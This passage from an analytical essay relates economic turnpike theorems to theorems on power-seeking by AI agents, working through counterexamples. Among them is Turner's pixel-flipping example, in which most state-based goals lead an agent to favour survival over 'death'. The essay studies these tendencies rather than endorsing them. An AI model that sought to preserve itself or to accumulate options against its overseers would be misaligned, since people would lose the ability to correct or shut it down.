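These rules describe planners whose only mistake is in choosing the destination. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish randomly turning a steering wheel from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Similarly, a planner who picks a final good at random can still follow the turnpike perfectly until the last period, while one who invests at random every period may leave it constantly. For the second planner, the useful result is the value-loss limit for agents that reach only a share 1 − η of the optimum.

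The two methods could be combined in a theorem about planners who choose a sector by some retargetable rule and then grow their capital reasonably well. Most targets would lead to the larger sector, and the value-loss limit would apply within it. This follows if the two decisions are separate, as in the example. It remains a conjecture if a single procedure produces both kinds of mistake, because a rule that responds symmetrically to targets may not respond symmetrically to investments.

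Turnpike theorems for MDPs can also help with a conjecture about agents that stop calculating early. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, "under rather mild conditions", if a sequence of decision rules converges to one with a majority tendency, the rules will show that tendency after some finite time. Their example is value iteration, whose starting values can be random. Shapiro's theorem already proves this for any single orbit without ties.

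No fixed number of rounds is enough for all orbits, however, if the starting values favour the smaller set. Suppose value iteration on the railway starts with a value of 10 for the village and 0 everywhere else. If the rewards are small enough, the starting values determine the choice for any given number of rounds, and every version of the reward function leads to the village. The conditions must therefore exclude such cases, for example by requiring starting values of zero or by letting the number of rounds depend on the rewards.

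A retargetability argument that counts whole growth paths cannot replace the value-loss argument. Suppose a planner chooses between growth and one alternative in each of ten periods, and can have any preferences over the 1,024 possible paths. Only 56 of these paths depart from growth at most twice. If each path is equally likely to be her single favourite, she departs at least three times in about 95 per cent of cases. Radner's planners stay near the turnpike because they care only about the final stock a path produces, and departures make that stock smaller.

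## Which counterexamples carry over from one theory to the other?

If a theorem's conclusion fails in an example that drops one of its assumptions, the theorem needs that assumption. An example that satisfies every assumption can't refute the theorem, but it can show that a stronger conclusion would be false. Growth theorists took an early interest in such cases. *The Norm of a Closed Technology and the Straight-Down-the-Turnpike Theorem*, a RAND paper, tries to distinguish classes of exceptions to the usual turnpike theorems. Several examples below break an assumption of Radner's theorem but, once translated, satisfy every assumption of a power-seeking theorem.

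### Several equally good growth paths

Radner assumed that every mix of activities except the turnpike's makes a loss. Suppose instead that an economy has only eggs and hens, measured in suitable units. Each period, one unit of eggs becomes two units of hens, and one unit of hens becomes two units of eggs. Balanced growth requires equal amounts of both, which then double every period. But if eggs and hens have the same price, both activities break even, so every mix is on the von Neumann facet, the set of mixes that lose no value.

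A planner who starts with three units of eggs and one of hens will have two of eggs and six of hens after one period, then twelve and four. The ratio of eggs to hens alternates between 3:1 and 1:3, while the value of her stock doubles every period, as it would on the turnpike. If she wants three units of eggs per unit of hens after 100 periods, her best plan is to discard nothing, which keeps her off the turnpike for all 100. So without strict loss, even the claim that a long plan spends only a small fraction of its periods off the turnpike can fail.

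The path never leaves the facet, however, so this part of the theory still holds. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, considered economies in which each industry's technology has flat faces, as it would with a finite list of techniques. In these economies, all efficient paths lie exactly on the facet for most of the plan. Average stocks can also still match the turnpike. If we divide out the doubling, the egg-and-hen stocks average two units of each, which are the turnpike's proportions. William Brock proved a similar result in 1970 for planners who add up undiscounted utility. If the best stationary path is unique, the average capital stock of an optimal path converges to the stock on that stationary path, even if the optimal path itself keeps cycling.

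McKenzie's 1963 theorem limits the number of exceptional periods only to a fraction of the plan's length. A fixed limit, the same for plans of any length, should also be possible if paths on the facet converge to the turnpike at a uniform rate and all prices are positive.

By the value-loss argument, the path is away from the facet for at most k periods, which divide the rest of the plan into at most k + 1 stretches. Within each stretch, the path can be far from the turnpike only in the first N and last N periods. The path is therefore far from the turnpike for at most k + 2N(k + 1) periods, however long the plan is.

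In power-seeking, the counterpart of a facet is a choice among actions that leave equally many options open. Suppose one train from home goes to the village and five others go to five junctions, each with trains to three towns of its own. A very patient traveller can settle in any of 16 places, the village or one of the 15 towns. If the rewards for settling in each place are drawn independently from the same distribution, she avoids the village for 15/16 of reward functions, but each junction is the best choice for only 3/16.

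The example satisfies every assumption of the power-seeking theorem, so it shows a limit of the theorem's conclusion rather than refuting it. Most goals can favour avoiding the smallest set of options even when no single action is favoured by most goals. Panek's multilane turnpike theorem has the same limitation.

### Goods that the fastest growth cannot make

Suppose seed grows by 10 per cent a period and oxen by 4 per cent. A planner can turn an ox into five sacks of seed at any time by working it to exhaustion on new fields, but only oxen produce oxen. The turnpike consists only of seed. If an ox is priced at five sacks, holding oxen makes a strict loss and both prices are positive, as Radner's proof requires.

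The proof fails at the comparison path because a stock of seed, however large, contains no target bundles if the planner wants any oxen. In the small economy with products A and B, a final conversion step solved this problem, but here no process turns seed back into oxen.

Suppose the planner starts with 1,000 oxen and wants to end with one ox for every five sacks of seed. She should convert oxen to seed at the start, when the seed has the longest time to grow. If her plan lasts 100 periods, she converts fewer than four oxen, because the seed from them grows enough to match the whole herd. After 50 periods, her seed is worth only 6 per cent as much as her oxen. It exceeds 10 per cent only in about the last 41 periods, whether the plan lasts 100 periods or 1,000.

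She therefore has a turnpike, but it is the slower one, and the same is true of every planner whose target contains both goods in fixed proportions. A planner who wants a hundred times as much seed per ox holds more than the 10 per cent for about the last 123 periods, and this number grows without limit as the share of oxen in the target shrinks. A planner who wants only seed is the limiting case and converts the whole herd at once. No single bound on the number of periods covers all targets, and however long the plan is, two planners with different targets can stay far apart throughout it.

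The economy in this example has two equilibrium growth factors, 1.10 and 1.04, and seed has a price of zero in the slower equilibrium. Von Neumann's assumption that every activity uses or makes every good rules out economies like this. Works on models of this kind include *Reducible Von Neumann Models And Uniqueness* and Roman Weil's 1970 article on "decomposable" economies.

An agent faces the same choice if it can sell something for money but can never buy it back. Turning the last ox into seed rules out every final stock that contains oxen, while keeping part of the herd leaves both goods obtainable. This is a counterexample to the informal inference from "most goals favour keeping options open" to "most goals favour growing as fast as possible", because here the fastest growth destroys options. It does not contradict any power-seeking theorem.

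### Thresholds in production

Radner also relied on constant returns to scale. If a small stock is less productive per unit than a larger one, a planner's starting point can determine where she ends up. *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (Skiba, 1978) studies plans with no end date in which returns increase at low levels of capital and decrease at high ones. *A Complete Characterization of Optimal Growth Paths in an Aggregated Model* (Dechert and Nishimura, 2012, reprinted from a 1983 article) works out the optimal paths in discrete time.

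For example, suppose a farmer can eat her grain or plant it. Her reward each period is the number of sacks she eats, and her discount factor is 0.5. Each of the first ten sacks she plants yields 1.5 sacks, each of the next five yields 3.6, and any more yield nothing. Planting 15 sacks therefore yields 33, so once she has planted 15, she can replant 15 from each harvest and eat the other 18.

If she starts with 12 sacks, she can plant them all and harvest 22.2. She then replants 15 and eats 7.2, and eats 18 in every later period. This plan is worth

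0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5² × 18/(1 − 0.5) = 12.6

which is more than the 12 she would get by eating everything now. If she starts with 11 sacks, the same plan yields only 3.6 sacks to eat after the first harvest and is worth 10.8, so she does better to eat all 11 and end with nothing. The threshold is 11.25 sacks. Her goal and her patience are the same on both sides of it.

Dechert and Nishimura assumed that an extra sack is worth less to someone who is already eating more, so their poor planner runs her stock down gradually. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2011) restate the result as two cases in *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model*. Either every optimal path leads to zero, or there is a critical stock below which optimal paths lead to zero and above which they lead to one positive steady state. The critical stock may be zero, in which case every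 planner with any capital accumulates.

They also prove that the critical stock falls continuously as the planner becomes more patient. In the farmer's case, raising the discount factor to 0.55 lowers it to about 6.7 sacks. When the discount factor is above 2/3, there is no critical stock, because even the least productive planting is worthwhile. But if small stocks cannot replace themselves, patience does not remove the critical stock, which approaches the smallest self-sustaining stock as the discount factor approaches 1. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2025) found a similar dependence on patience in *Critical capital stock in a continuous-time growth model*.

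These examples show that the long-run path can depend on the starting stock, even when the goal and the technology are fixed. They don't contradict Majumdar and Nermuth's theorem, because it allows increasing returns and compares planners who start with the same stock.

They also do not contradict the power-seeking theorems, which compare actions available from the same state. Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the farmer with 11 sacks, because the timing differs and so the futures that begin with planting contain no copy of eating everything today. The example does undermine inferences from behaviour to goals, because an agent that uses up its resources when poor might not do so when rich.

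### Heavy discounting

Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that in standard growth models with a small enough discount factor, the rule that gives the next stock from the current one "can be of any type". For any twice-differentiable rule, they construct a growth problem in which it is optimal. The rule can even be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting stock lead to very different paths. Turnpike theorems that require a discount factor close to 1 still hold, but they can't be extended to all discount factors without other assumptions. Radner's theorem also holds, because his planners have no running reward. For power-seeking, the construction proves only that some utility function makes a given rule optimal, not how many do. Khan and Piazza describe later work on which rules can be optimal in particular models, such as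 those of forestry.

### Goals about histories and actions

Utility in that construction depends on both the current stock and the next one, so it can reflect what a planner does as well as what she has. Turner has examined what happens to the power-seeking results when goals depend on actions or whole histories.

In one of his examples, an agent sees an image of four black or white pixels and must choose one to flip in each of 50 periods. If it chooses pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that its later choices have no effect on the image. If it chooses pixel 2 first, it keeps control. The number of outcomes on each side depends on what the agent's goal can distinguish:

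| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The final image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ |
| The whole sequence of actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ |

Turner counts all 16 possible images in the first row, but a fixed number of flips can reach only the eight with the right parity. This correction does not affect his argument. If goals depend only on the sequence of images, a majority of them favour survival, by about 3 × 10²⁹ to one. If they also depend on actions, the majority disappears, because a dead agent can still choose pixels and its goal can depend on which useless choices it makes. We can pair each history that begins with pixel 1 with one that begins with pixel 2, so each goal that favours survival has a counterpart that favours death.

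The counting theorem still holds. Each set of histories contains a copy of the other, so the theorem gives a majority in both directions, which is a tie. The example refutes the claim that, whatever goals are about, most of them favour keeping options open, but it doesn't affect the results for goals about states or observations.

Turner also concludes that if an agent has *coherent* preferences over histories of actions and observations, we cannot infer from their coherence alone whether it will try to survive. Coherent preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and therefore amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Ordinary reward functions cannot express all such preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses preference orderings that no Markov reward, the kind attached to states and actions in an MDP, can express.

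Chess programs illustrate the difference between valuing a move for itself and valuing it for where it leads. A program that gives every position a random value and looks only one move ahead plays at random. If it looks several moves ahead, it tends to keep more moves available, because a position with more continuations is more likely to lead to one with a very high value. The deeper-searching program beats versions of itself that search less deeply, although its values have nothing to do with winning.

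How much the tie matters depends on which goals agents have. It is easy to write down a goal about actions that gives no reason to survive, such as "always choose pixel 1", but harder to think of one about states, apart from a goal that values being dead. Almost all of the goals in the last row of the table, however, are arbitrary lists of values for 50-step sequences, and optimal behaviour under them looks like random twitching. Few people would want to build an agent with such a goal, so the tie is no better as a forecast than the majority it replaces.

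### Planners who care about the path

Radner's theorem depends even more on what goals are about, because it has to hold for every goal it covers. If planners can have any preferences over whole growth paths, every feasible path is optimal for some planner, so the theorem fails. Counting goals instead of requiring the theorem to hold for all of them does not restore it, as the example with 1,024 paths showed.

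Growth theorists have relaxed the assumption in more limited ways. Epstein (1987), in *The Global Stability of Efficient Intertemporal Allocations*, proved turnpike results for consumers whose utility is not a sum of separate amounts for each period, but whose past consumption does not change how they rank future consumption. Epstein had shown a year earlier that when past consumption does change this ranking, as when people form habits, the turnpike result holds only if the influence of the past on current tastes fades over time.

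Radner's own proof tolerates a limited concern for the path. Suppose a planner multiplies the number of target bundles in her final stock by a factor between 1/κ and 1, which depends in any way she likes on the path she took. In the worst case, the comparison path gets the factor 1/κ and her chosen path gets 1. The chain of inequalities then gives

τ ≤ [ln(p·y₀ / (ρ(y) p·ȳ)) + ln κ] / ln(1/δ)

so caring about the path adds at most ln κ / ln(1/δ) exceptional periods, however long the plan is. In the earlier example with 150 sacks and 20 oxen, δ was 0.95 and the limit was 14 periods. If the planner would give up as much as half of her final stock for a path she prefers, κ is 2 and the limit rises to 27.

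The bound fails if the planner's concern for the path can grow with the length of the plan. Suppose she enjoys variety and would give up 10 per cent of her final stock for each period she spends off the turnpike. If each period off the turnpike reduces that stock by only 5 per cent, she should spend the whole plan off it.
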